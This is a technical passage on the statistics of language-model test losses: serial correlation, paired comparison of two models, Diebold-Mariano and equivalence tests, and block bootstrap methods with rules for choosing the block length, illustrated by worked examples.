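Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, later obtained an H of about 0.65 for human-written text. They used three models to score encyclopedia articles, patents, news, scientific papers and legislative bills, keeping only 400 tokens of each document. They describe these estimates as less accurate than the earlier ones. They also dropped the first 64 tokens to avoid "warm-up effects". A steady fall in loss at the beginning of a document puts a run of values above the mean, which raises H even without long-range dependence. The length of the texts also changed, so the lower estimate can't be attributed to the dropped tokens alone.

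Lufkin and colleagues' newer measurements cover far longer distances, but they show how much earlier text helps prediction and don't provide a Hurst parameter for the losses. The evidence for lasting correlation in test losses therefore comes more from differences between whole documents, which the Hurst studies probably removed, than from the Hurst parameter.

### What averaging into windows and batches does

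Many loss series have one value per window, or one per batch (a group of windows that the model processes together). Averaging over whole windows removes the repeating window pattern, because each value contains one complete copy of it. Averaging also reduces the correlation that short-range dependence causes between neighbouring values. In the autoregressive model with f = 0.5, only the few tokens closest to the border are noticeably correlated with tokens in the next window.

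Correlation that extends over a whole document becomes stronger instead. Suppose that any two tokens of a document have the correlation r, and take two averages of m tokens each from the document. What they have in common is the document's level, with variance s²r. Each average also has variance of its own from single tokens, which shrinks to s²(1 − r)/m. The correlation between the two averages is therefore

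mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The table compares the two cases, using an invented r of 0.02 for the second.

| Tokens per value | Correlation of neighbouring values, short-range only | Correlation of neighbouring values, whole document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 0.0007 | 0.95 |

A correlation that is barely visible between tokens can thus dominate a series of window losses. If each document in this example filled exactly ten windows, intervals from independently resampled tokens would need to be 14 times as wide, and intervals from independently resampled windows would still need to be 3.1 times as wide. If the correlation were only short-range, resampling windows independently would give almost exactly the right width.

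A batch of eight consecutive windows holds 8,192 tokens, so most 3,500-token articles fall entirely within one batch, and neighbouring batches are correlated mainly through articles split between them. A 131,000-token document, however, spans 16 batches. Neighbouring batches can also share many articles, even short ones, if each batch contains windows from distant parts of the stream and the next batch continues from each of those places.

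The meaning of a block length of 5 therefore depends on whether it counts tokens or batches. Tsipidi and colleagues found that the median English clause has 11 tokens, so a five-token block covers less than half of a typical clause and keeps almost none of the correlation within a document. Five batches of 8,192 tokens each contain about a dozen articles of 3,500 tokens, or less than a third of a document of 131,000 tokens. A test set of a million tokens has room for 200,000 non-overlapping five-token blocks but only 24 five-batch blocks.

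## Comparing two models on the same text

People who measure test losses usually want to know which of two models predicts a text better. Hard passages tend to raise both models' losses, so the uncertainty in either mean loss is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the difference between the two means. The bootstrap should therefore resample the series of paired differences, each of which is model A's loss minus model B's loss on the same token, window or document. The mean of these differences equals the difference between the mean losses, so pairing changes the confidence interval but not the estimate.

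### Shared difficulty cancels

The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if text that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Let model A have the twelve window losses used earlier, and let model B do slightly worse in six of the windows:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
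| A | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| A − B | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Model A has a mean loss of 3.00 nats and model B has 3.05, so model A is ahead by 0.05 nats. The variance of the differences is 0.1150 + 0.1042 − 2 × 0.1083 = 0.0025. Without the covariance term it would be 0.2192, or 88 times as large. An independent bootstrap of the twelve differences gives an interval from −0.075 to −0.025. Treating the two loss series as unrelated gives about −0.31 to 0.21, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell which model is better.

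### The correlation that counts

An interval for the gap has to allow for serial correlation in the differences between the two models' losses, not in either model's losses. If each loss is the sum of a part that both models share and a part of its own, subtraction removes the shared part and any serial correlation in it. In the example, the lag-1 correlation is 0.70 for model A and 0.65 for model B, but −0.08 for the differences. Diebold (2012) points out in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the differences can be stable even if the shared part drifts without returning to a fixed level.

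The differences can also be strongly correlated. Suppose model B's six bad windows were windows 4 to 9, perhaps because they cover a topic it handles less well. The differences would have the same mean and variance as before, and the independent bootstrap would give the same interval. But the correlation would be 0.58 at lag 1 and 0.17 at lag 2, which gives a variance inflation factor of 2.5 and an interval about 1.6 times as wide. If model B's loss were instead always 1.1 times model A's, the difference would be −0.1 times model A's loss and would have the same serial correlation as that loss.

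The differences between two models' losses can be strongly correlated within a document even when each model's losses are almost uncorrelated. In an invented example, both models' per-token losses share a component with variance 9.9 and no serial correlation. Model A's loss has an additional component with variance 0.1, of which 0.02 is constant within each document. Two tokens of a document then have a correlation of 0.002 in model A's losses but 0.2 in the differences. With 101 tokens per document, the equal-group formula gives a variance inflation factor of 1.2 for the losses and 21 for the differences. The paired interval is still narrower than the unpaired one, but resampling single tokens would make it 4.6 times too narrow.

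This problem arises in economic forecasting. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) compares a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with two naive ones, a constant 2% and a rolling average. The naive forecasts' errors were highly correlated over time, and so were the loss differences. As a result, the usual test failed to detect that the naive forecasts were less accurate at short horizons. A forecast's advantage over a poor competitor can therefore be harder to detect than its advantage over a nearly equal one.

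The cancellation was partial in Liu and Peng's speech recognition data. Using speakers as blocks also widened the interval for the difference, but by less than it widened the interval for a single system.

### Separate intervals and separate draws

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but it can miss differences that the paired interval detects. The separate intervals don't overlap only when the gap between the mean losses is larger than the sum of their half-widths. That sum is never smaller than the half-width of the paired interval and is usually much larger. For two equally wide intervals, the shortcut requires a gap 1.4 times as large as the paired method does if the mean losses are uncorrelated, 4.5 times as large if their correlation is 0.9, and 14 times as large if it is 0.99. In the twelve-window example, the separate intervals are roughly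 2.8 to 3.2 and 2.9 to 3.2, so they overlap almost completely, although the paired interval excludes zero.

In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) reject the overlap check for this reason. They compared their forecasts of electricity demand with those of a competition's winner by resampling blocks of paired errors. For each resample, they recalculated 1 minus the ratio of the two mean absolute errors. On the original data, the mean absolute error was 9.9 gigawatts for their forecasts and 10.9 for the winner's. From the bootstrap, they estimated a probability above 90% that their forecasts were better.

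A program can also lose the pairing by drawing positions for model A and then drawing new ones for model B. One resample might then contain the hard passage twice for model A and not at all for model B. Both models have to use the same resampled indices. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) draws one set of example indices per resample and applies it to all methods, including when the score is perplexity.

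Taking the differences first and then resampling them has the same effect. With several models, drawing the indices once and reusing them is easier. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) does this for models that generate text from random noise. Texts with the same index start from the same noise in every model, and each resample applies its 1,024 indices to all models and all three training seeds.

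### Perplexity ratios and pieces of unequal length

The exponential of a difference is a ratio, so

e^(mean loss of A − mean loss of B) = perplexity of A / perplexity of B

For the twelve windows, e^−0.05 = 0.951, so model A's perplexity is 4.9% lower. The ends of the interval, −0.075 and −0.025 nats, convert in the same way to ratios of 0.928 and 0.975. If the interval for the difference excludes 0, the interval for the ratio excludes 1. A gap in perplexity points, such as 20.1 against 21.1, can't be converted this way because it depends on the level of both losses, so its interval requires calculating both perplexities in every resample and subtracting them.

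Perplexity gives every token the same weight. If the pieces differ in length, averaging their mean losses gives a token in a short piece too much weight. The remedy is a ratio-of-sums estimator. For piece i, let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the two models' summed losses and mᵢ the number of predicted tokens. The mean difference per token is

Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / Σ mᵢ

Suppose model A's loss is lower than model B's by 0.20 nats per token on a 100-token article and higher by 0.02 on a 900-token article. The differences in total loss (A minus B) are −20 and +18 nats, so the mean difference per token is −2/1,000 = −0.002 nats. Averaging the two articles' means would instead give −0.09 nats and make model A look clearly better.

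Both sums have to be recalculated for every resample, because the number of tokens depends on the pieces drawn. If the short article is drawn twice, the total difference is −40 over 200 tokens, or −0.20 per token. Dividing by the original 1,000 tokens would wrongly give −0.04. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) does the same for a ratio of two mean squared errors, resampling matched pairs of results and recalculating the whole ratio each time.

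### Paired resampling by window

*Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth*, the study of memory-saving methods that resamples whole windows, applies paired resampling to real losses. Its methods, called Geodesia-KV, compress the cache in which a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. For the book test, the model read 16,384 tokens from the middle of each of eleven books and then predicted 64 more, once with each method, so every method was tested on the same tokens. The study averaged the paired differences in loss, resampled the eleven windows 20,000 times and converted the results to perplexity ratios.

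One comparison was between Quest, an existing method that reads only the parts of the cache that seem most relevant, and a version that also compresses the cache. The perplexity ratio was 1.00516, with an interval from 1.00076 to 1.00945. The bootstrap therefore detected a difference of half a percent with only eleven windows. Separate intervals for each model would not have detected it, because the books differ so much in difficulty. According to one sentence in the study, compression raised perplexity, but the tables give 15.961 with compression and 16.043 without it. Dividing the second figure by the first reproduces the ratio, so the compressed version did better. Stating which model's perplexity is the numerator prevents such mix-ups.

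The other comparison was between a Geodesia-KV method and KIVI-4, an existing method that needs about the same amount of memory. Geodesia-KV's perplexity was 0.69% higher on the first six books and 0.10% higher on all eleven, where the interval extended about 0.9 percentage points to each side. The study concludes that the difference is too small to measure with this much data, and that Geodesia-KV reaches the same level of perplexity with slightly less memory.

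Each of the eleven windows came from a different book, so resampling them independently is reasonable. If they had been consecutive passages from one book, the differences in loss between the two models might have been correlated across windows, and pairing would not have removed that correlation.

### Loss differences in forecasting

Economists have treated loss differences as a correlated series since the 1990s. Diebold gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey's error was lower, but perhaps only by chance. The Diebold-Mariano test, which he published with Roberto Mariano in 1995, divides the mean loss difference by a standard error that allows for serial correlation. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test requires the differences,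 but not the losses themselves, to have a constant mean, a finite variance and correlations that depend only on the lag.

The squared standard error of the mean difference is the variance of the differences times their variance inflation factor, divided by n. With a factor of 3, a mean difference that would be 3.0 standard errors from zero if the differences were independent is only 1.73 standard errors from zero, and is no longer significant. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive correlation as typical of loss differences in macroeconomics.

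The test also works for probability forecasts if the loss is a proper scoring rule, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains. Under such a rule, forecasters minimise their expected loss by giving the probabilities they believe. The per-token loss is a proper scoring rule. Ideal forecasts made k steps ahead have errors that are correlated over at most k − 1 steps, so Diebold and Mariano originally counted only those lags. Doing the same for language models is risky because they predict one step ahead. With k = 1 there are no lags to count, and the test becomes an ordinary paired test that assumes independence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* reports that an estimator designed for correlated series tends to give larger variances, particularly in large samples.

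Diebold stresses that the test compares forecasts, not the models that produced them. For neural networks, a significant result means that one trained network predicts this kind of text better than the other. It doesn't show that the same design would predict better again if trained with a different seed.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduces a procedure for comparing more than two models that returns a set of models instead of a single winner. In large samples, a 95% set contains the best model with probability at least 95%. The procedure has a bootstrap version.

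1. Draw resamples of positions in blocks, store them, and use them for every model.
2. For each model still in the set, calculate how far its mean loss exceeds the average of the set, in standard errors. Note the largest value.
3. Find the corresponding largest value in each resample, after subtracting the observed excesses so that all models count as equally good.
4. If the observed value exceeds 95% of the resampled ones, remove the model it belongs to and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

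When the data are uninformative, a model confidence set contains many models. A table in the appendix to Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) covers 19 forecasts of US consumer prices. With a block length of 6, the 90% set contains 5 of them for the volatile years 1970–1983 and 18 for the calmer years 1984–1996.

With two models, the procedure reduces to a Diebold-Mariano test, as Bauer and Kazak (2025) note in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*. They add that the method with the lower average loss may still be worse under certain conditions, such as a financial crisis, and build a separate set for each condition. Similarly, a language model with the lower average loss may have the higher loss on legal texts or poems.

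### Showing that two models are equivalent

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's value of a US share index will equal today's. It found no significant difference over 966 trading days using the Diebold-Mariano test, and attributes this to a lack of statistical power rather than to equal accuracy.

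To show equivalence, one has to fix a margin beforehand, such as 0.03 nats, within which a difference would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then follow, each at the 5% level. One tries to rule out a true difference of −0.03 or less, the other a true difference of 0.03 or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin, since that interval leaves out 5% on each side. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once. Ternovtsii and Bilak used such tests with a margin of 1 perplexity point, about 0.03 nats at their perplexities of around 34. (Hansen and colleagues also speak of an "equivalence test", but theirs starts from the assumption that the models are equal and looks for evidence against it.)

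The difference between two models' losses can be statistically significant and still small enough for the models to count as equivalent. Yu and Zhou's interval of −0.0255 to −0.0232 nats excludes zero but lies entirely within an equivalence margin of ±0.03 nats. If an interval contains both zero and one of the margin's limits, neither conclusion is justified.

An interval that is too narrow excludes zero too often when the models are equally good, and fits inside the margin too often when the true difference is as large as the margin. The table gives the error rates for intervals that ignore serial correlation in the differences, assuming a normal distribution and a margin that is wide compared with the standard error.

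| Variance inflation factor of the differences | Equal models declared different | Models at the margin declared equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.86 | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 26% | 17% |
| 5.67 | 41% | 24% |
| 19 | 65% | 35% |

Having too few values has a similar effect, as the comparison with KIVI-4 shows. Its 95% interval is 0.10% ± about 0.9%, so a 90% interval would run from about −0.7% to 0.9%. That is within a margin of 1%, so the two methods would count as equivalent. But percentile intervals from only eleven windows are too narrow even if the windows are independent. Correcting for this moves the upper end to about 1%, the edge of the margin.

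## How the block bootstrap builds an interval

The block bootstrap works like the independent bootstrap, except that it draws runs of consecutive values instead of single values, so the resamples keep the correlation within each run.

### The algorithm

The input is a series of n paired loss differences in text order and a block length b.

1. Cut the series into blocks of b consecutive differences.
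2. Draw n/b blocks at random with replacement, rounding n/b up if it isn't a whole number.
3. Join the blocks in the order drawn and cut off anything beyond n values.
4. Compute the mean of this resample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 some 10,000 times.
6. Sort the means and take the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile as the limits of the interval.

When b = 1, the block bootstrap is the same as the independent bootstrap. When b = n, every resample is the original series, so the interval has zero width. Useful block lengths are well between these extremes.

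Descriptions of the method differ on how to round the number of blocks. Bühlmann rounds up and uses only part of the last block, as above. Lahiri (1999), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Block Bootstrap Methods*, rounds down, which leaves the resample slightly shorter than the original. For 122 batches and b = 5, the resample then has 120 values and the interval is about 0.8% wider.

The order of values doesn't affect a mean, so a program can add up each block once and then draw from those sums. Statistics that depend on order need more care, because joining two blocks puts values side by side that were not adjacent in the text. Bühlmann gives the example of the lag-1 correlation, which requires resampling pairs of adjacent values instead of single values.

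### Twelve differences by hand

Suppose two models have these invented differences (A − B) on twelve consecutive windows, in hundredths of a nat:

−6, −7, −5, −4, −1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −3, −5, −7

The mean is −3, so model A is ahead by 0.03 nats, but its lead disappears in the middle of the text. The lag-1 correlation is 0.70. With b = 3 there are four blocks:

| Block | Differences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
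| 1 | −6, −7, −5 | −6 |
| 2 | −4, −1, 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −3, −5, −7 | −5 |

If the first resample consists of blocks 3, 1, 3 and 2, its values are 1, 0, −1, −6, −7, −5, 1, 0, −1, −4, −1, 2, with a mean of −1.75. A second resample, of blocks 4, 1, 4 and 2, has a mean of −4.25. Drawing block 4 twice adds six differences of −3 or lower, which pulls the mean down much further than drawing two low single values could.

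The block means in the table deviate from −3 by −3, 2, 3 and −2, so their variance is (9 + 4 + 9 + 4)/4 = 6.5. Each resampled mean averages four independent draws of these block means, so its variance is 6.5/4 = 1.625. For the independent bootstrap, the twelve single values have variance 9, so the mean of twelve draws has variance 9/12 = 0.75. The block bootstrap variance is therefore about 2.2 times as large.

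Four blocks allow only 4⁴ = 256 different draws, few enough to list. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their means give an interval from −0.055 to −0.005 nats. The independent bootstrap gives about −0.047 to −0.013. The widening ratio, the width of the block bootstrap interval divided by that of the independent one, is about 1.5.

### Four ways to form the blocks

The example used adjacent, non-overlapping blocks, an approach that goes back to Carlstein. Its weakness is that the block boundaries are arbitrary. Here, one boundary separates windows 6 and 7, the only two in which model B has the lower loss. Moving the boundaries one window later would have put both in the same block.

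Moving blocks remove this arbitrariness. Kunsch, and separately Liu and Singh (1992), used every run of b consecutive values as a possible block, so the blocks overlap. Twelve differences contain ten runs of three (windows 1–3, 2–4 and so on up to 10–12). But the first difference belongs to one of these runs and the second to two, while the middle ones belong to three. On average, a resample contains the first difference 0.4 times, the second 0.8 times and a middle one 1.2 times.

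Circular blocks, which Politis and Romano proposed in 1992, even this out by treating the series as a ring. Window 1 follows window 12, which adds the blocks (11, 12, 1) and (12, 1, 2), so every difference belongs to exactly three blocks. But the added blocks join windows from opposite ends of the text. In the example, both ends are strongly negative, so these blocks resemble a long stretch in which model A does well, and the standard error goes up. In a series of thousands of values, the few artificial joins have little effect.

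Politis and Romano also introduced random block lengths in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). Their procedure starts at a random position on the ring. After each value, it moves to a new random position with probability 1/b and otherwise takes the next value in the series. Block lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean b. For b = 3, a third of the blocks contain a single value and about 9% contain more than six.

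If all blocks have three values, joins occur only after every third value in a resample. The correlation between neighbours therefore depends on their position in the resample, even if it was the same throughout the original series. When block lengths are drawn at random from a geometric distribution, a join is equally likely everywhere, so the resampled series is stationary. This is convenient for some statistics, but Lahiri found that it does little to reduce the bias in the estimated variance of a mean, contrary to what many people had believed.

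The table applies all four variants to the twelve differences, with b = 3 or a mean length of 3.

| Method | Average of the resampled means (nats) | Standard error (nats) | Standard error relative to independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.030 | 0.0087 | 1 |
| Non-overlapping blocks | −0.030 | 0.0127 | 1.47 |
| Moving blocks | −0.023 | 0.0122 | 1.41 |
| Circular blocks | −0.030 | 0.0134 | 1.55 |
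| Stationary bootstrap | −0.030 | 0.0121 | 1.40 |

Twelve values are too few to rank the variants by their standard errors. The different average for moving blocks, however, is a systematic effect.

### End effects and recentring

Model A's advantage is greatest at the two ends of the series, which the moving block bootstrap samples less often than the middle. The resampled means therefore scatter around −0.023 instead of the observed −0.030. Their middle 95% runs from −0.048 to 0.000, so the interval just reaches zero.

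The remedy is to subtract the average of the resampled means from each resampled mean and add the observed mean. Lahiri and Bühlmann both centre moving blocks on this bootstrap average. In the example, the recentred interval runs from −0.054 to −0.007 and excludes zero. Circular blocks and the stationary bootstrap don't need this step because their resampled means average exactly to the observed mean. Non-overlapping blocks don't need it either if b divides n. Otherwise, they omit some values at the end, which can also shift the centre.

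The shift is the share of weight that the ends lose, (b − 1)/(n − b + 1), times the amount by which the end values differ from the mean. If the blocks are much longer than the distance over which values are correlated, the shift is typically about √(2b/(3n)) standard errors. This is 0.17 standard errors for a series of 24 blocks and 0.03 for a series of 1,000 blocks. Recentring takes only one line of code, so there is no reason to leave it out.

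*Time-series Bootstraps*, the documentation of the Python package arch, recommends against moving blocks because they under-sample the ends of the series. Besides the percentile interval, arch offers a "basic" interval, which reflects the percentiles around the observed mean. With moving blocks, this reverses the shift instead of removing it. In the example, the basic interval runs from −0.060 to −0.013, which is too low by as much as the percentile interval was too high.

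An interval that takes only its width from the bootstrap avoids the shift. Doumèche and colleagues, for instance, used the standard deviation of 3,000 resamples with b = 24 and measured a one-sided limit from the observed score. The stationary bootstrap, which they present as the answer to both the shift and the difficulty of choosing b, removes the shift because it uses wrapping, and circular blocks of fixed length do this equally well. It still requires a choice of mean block length.

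The following pseudocode uses circular blocks.

```
input: differences d[0], ..., d[n-1]; block length b; resamples R

repeat R times:
    total = 0
    count = 0
    while count < n:
        start = random integer from 0 to n-1
        length = min(b, n - count)
        for j = 0 to length-1:
            total = total + d[(start + j) mod n]
        count = count + length
    store total / n

return the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored means
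```

The stationary bootstrap replaces b in the loop with a new geometric random number of mean b for each block. The moving block bootstrap draws the start from 0 to n − b and recentres the stored means at the end. If the pieces of text differ in length, the loop stores the ratio of sums from the previous section instead of total / n.

Ready-made functions differ in their defaults. R Documentation's *Bootstrapping of Time Series* describes tsboot, which generates resamples from a fitted model unless users ask for blocks. The blocks can have fixed or random lengths, and by default tsboot wraps the end of the series around to its start.

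### Which correlations the blocks keep

The variance of a block's mean follows from the earlier formula for a correlated mean, with b in place of n:

(s²/b) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/b) rₖ]

where the sum runs over the lags from 1 to b − 1. A resample averages n/b blocks drawn independently of one another, so its mean has this variance divided by n/b:

variance of the resampled mean ≈ (s²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/b) rₖ]

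In a block of b values, only b − k have their partner at distance k in the same block. Blocks of fixed length b therefore give the correlation at lag k a weight of 1 − k/b and lose it entirely from lag b onwards. In blocks of five, for example, four of the five values keep their next neighbour, but only one keeps its neighbour four places on. In the true variance, the weight is 1 − k/n and the sum continues to lag n − 1.

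Politis explains that the method therefore estimates the variance inflation for stretches of length b, not for the whole series. This works only because the two become nearly equal once b is large enough. He also notes that the resulting variance is practically the same as an estimate Bartlett proposed in 1946, long before the bootstrap. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, give a formula for computing this variance from the block means without random draws.

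In the first-order autoregressive model with f = 0.5, the true variance inflation factor of a long series is 3. Blocks of five recover

1 + 2 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.0625) = 2.2

The stationary bootstrap replaces the weight 1 − k/b with approximately (1 − 1/b)ᵏ, the probability that no jump occurs within k steps. This weight never reaches zero, so a mean length of five recovers a slightly larger factor, 2.3. The table gives the recovered factor for several block lengths. The last two columns are for fixed lengths and assume the series has enough blocks that chance errors in the estimated variance are negligible.

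| b | Factor, fixed length | Factor, stationary bootstrap | Width relative to the correct interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.78 | 87% |
| 5 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 0.86 | 91% |
| 14 | 2.71 | 2.73 | 0.95 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0.99 | 95% |

Even short blocks remove most of the underestimate of the variance here, but the remaining shortfall shrinks slowly as blocks get longer. Lahiri proved that all four variants have the same shortfall in large samples. Nordman (2009), in *A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance*, writes it as G/b, where b is the block length and G is the sum of |k| times the covariance at lag k over all positive and negative lags. Doubling the block length therefore halves the shortfall. In this model G is 4 in units of s², so the shortfall is 0.8 for b = 5 and 0.29 for b = 14.

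G weights each correlation by its distance, so weak correlation over long distances needs much longer blocks. In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.02 at each of the first hundred lags and zero beyond, and the true factor is 5. Blocks of five give a factor of only 1.08, so the interval is almost as narrow as under independent resampling. Blocks of 100 give 3.0, and blocks of 200 give 4.0. An analysis that uses short blocks can therefore appear to account for serial correlation while barely changing the interval.

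Two refinements reduce the shortfall. Politis doubles the variance estimate for block length b and subtracts the estimate for b/2. In the autoregressive example with b = 14, this gives 2 × 2.714 − 2.433 = 2.996, almost exactly the true factor. However, the combined estimate can be negative, and it has no corresponding set of resampled means from which to read percentiles. Paparoditis and Politis developed a method that tapers each block by shrinking the values near its edges towards a target value before joining the blocks. The shortfall then decreases as 1/b² instead of 1/b, and the method still produces a full set of resampled means.

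### When the method is valid

The theory assumes a stationary series. Encyclopedia articles in random order are close to stationary, but a test set with all its news articles first and all its poems last is not, because the expected difference between two models' losses may change when the genre changes. According to Politis, block methods tolerate mild departures from stationarity.

When a series has a repeating pattern, Politis recommends making b a multiple of the period and starting blocks only at the beginning of a period. The rise in loss at the start of each context window is such a pattern. If the series has one value per token and the windows have 1,024 tokens, each block should consist of whole windows. Every resample then contains the right number of window starts, so the pattern adds no spurious variance.

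Correlation also has to fade quickly enough. Nordman's results require the sum of k|rₖ| over all lags k to be finite. The autoregressive model easily meets this condition. Correlations that decline like 1/k² have a finite sum but fail the condition, because k|rₖ| then declines like 1/k, and the sum of 1/k grows without limit.

The block length b has to grow with n, but more slowly than n. If b stays at 5, the recovered factor in the autoregressive example stays at 2.2 however long the test set is. If b is always a tenth of n, only ten non-overlapping blocks fit in the data, and the estimated variance is as erratic with a million values as with a thousand. Making b proportional to the cube root of n meets both requirements. For example, b could be 10 for 1,000 values and 100 for a million, which increases the number of non-overlapping blocks from 100 to 10,000.

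Very large losses can also be a problem, since the theorem that Politis and White use for the error of the variance estimate requires a finite moment of order slightly above six. Per-token losses should satisfy this if the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, because the chance of a loss above x nats is then at most the vocabulary size times e⁻ˣ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no more than about one loss in 10,000 would exceed 20 nats.

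### How precise the variants are

Besides its systematic shortfall, the estimated variance has a random error that depends on the number of blocks in the series. The standard deviation of this error is about √(2b/n) times the true variance for non-overlapping blocks. For moving and circular blocks it is about √(4b/(3n)) times the true variance, because overlapping blocks use the data more fully. With n = 1,000 and b = 10, these are 14% and 12% of the true variance. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the estimated variance, so it varies by about 7% and 6%. Increasing b from 5 to 14 in the autoregressive example widened the interval by 10%, so the block length usually matters more than the choice between these variants.

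The stationary bootstrap had an undeservedly poor reputation for ten years. Lahiri calculated that the variance of its estimate was at least twice that of non-overlapping blocks and at least three times that of moving blocks, and far larger for some series. This seemed plausible because random block lengths add another source of randomness. In 2004, Politis and White corrected part of the result. They put the stationary bootstrap's efficiency at 33% to 48% of that of circular blocks, based on mean squared errors at each method's best block length.

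Nordman then traced the remaining discrepancy to an apparent sign error in Lahiri's proof. With the sign corrected, the stationary bootstrap has the same variance as non-overlapping blocks in large samples. Its efficiency relative to circular blocks is then (2/3)^(2/3), or 76%, so it needs one and a half times as many values to estimate the variance equally well. Nordman also simulated three autoregressive series, with f = 0, 0.3 and −0.5, and the ratio of the stationary bootstrap's variance to that of non-overlapping blocks approached 1 in each as the series grew longer. In Lahiri's simulations with 100 and 400 values, the stationary bootstrap did worse than non-overlapping blocks in all three models tested, but this doesn't contradict Nordman's result, which concerns long series.

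For a mean loss difference, circular blocks are a sensible default because they have the smaller random error and centre the interval correctly. The main argument for the stationary bootstrap is that, as Politis and White point out, its results depend less on the chosen block length. This can outweigh a modest loss of efficiency when it is unclear how far the correlation extends.

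## Choosing the block length

All four variants need a block length. Blocks that are too short make the interval too narrow, and blocks that are too long make its width unreliable. A formula gives the length that best balances these problems, and several methods estimate this length from data.

### The trade-off

Let g be the sum of the covariances at all lags, including lag 0 and the negative lags. In a long series, the variance of the mean is g/n, so g is s² times the variance inflation factor. The block bootstrap's estimate of g has two errors that depend on b:

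- It is too low by about G/b, where G is the earlier sum of |k| times the covariance at lag k.
- It varies from sample to sample, with a variance of about Db/n. D is (4/3)g² for circular and moving blocks, and 2g² for non-overlapping blocks and the stationary bootstrap.

The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore about

G²/b² + Db/n

Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −2G²/b³ + D/n, equals zero:

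b = (2G²/D)^(1/3) × n^(1/3)

In the autoregressive model with f = 0.5, G is 4 and g is 3 in units of s², so D is 12 for circular blocks. With n = 1,000, the best block length is (32/12)^(1/3) × 10 = 13.9, which rounds to 14. For the stationary bootstrap, D is 18 and the best mean block length is 12.1.

The table shows both errors for circular blocks in this example, as percentages of the true variance.

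| b | Average shortfall | Standard deviation | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 8% | 28% |
| 10 | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| 14 | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| 20 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| 50 | 8% | 26% | 27% |
| 100 | 11% | 37% | 38% |

The shortfall rises again at b = 100 because of a smaller effect the formula omits. The bootstrap measures the spread of the block means around the observed mean instead of the true one, which lowers the estimate by a further fraction of about b/n. *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (Nordman and Lahiri, 2014) shows that this barely changes the best length in long series.

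The combined error is nearly the same from b = 10 to b = 20, so a rough estimate of the best length is good enough. The best length grows with the cube root of the series length, so a series eight times as long needs blocks only twice as long. The longer series then contains four times as many blocks, and the combined error halves. With a million values, the best length in this example is 139 and the error is below 2%.

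Stronger correlation requires longer blocks. For n = 1,000, the best circular length is 4 if f is 0.1 and 51 if f is 0.9. Leaving out the constant and using n^(1/3) gives a length of 10, which is right if f is about 0.36.

The best block length grows more slowly with the number of values, n, for intervals that divide each resampled mean by its own standard error. Nordman and Lahiri give a best length proportional to n^(1/4) for the distribution of such a standardised mean. The R package blocklength, which Stashevsky documents in *Select an Optimal Block-Length to Bootstrap Dependent Data (Block Bootstrap)*, uses n^(1/4) for one-sided distributions and n^(1/5) for two-sided ones. As n rises from a thousand to a million, the best length grows tenfold under the cube-root rule, 5.6-fold under n^(1/4) and fourfold under n^(1/5). The percentile interval for a mean loss difference doesn't standardise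 the resampled means. Errors in the estimated variance therefore directly affect its width, so the cube-root rate is appropriate.

### The Politis–White rule

In practice G and g are unknown, and correlations estimated at long lags are mostly noise. Politis and White therefore use only the lags before the correlations become negligible.

1. Compute the sample correlations r(k).
2. Find the smallest lag m that is followed by at least five correlations in a row within ±2√(log₁₀(n)/n). For n = 1,000 these limits are ±0.11.
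3. Give lags up to m a weight of 1. Beyond m, let the weight fall in a straight line to 0 at lag 2m. A graph of these weights has a flat top.
4. Estimate g as 1 plus twice the weighted sum of r(k), and G as twice the weighted sum of k × r(k). Both are in units of s², which cancel in the next step.
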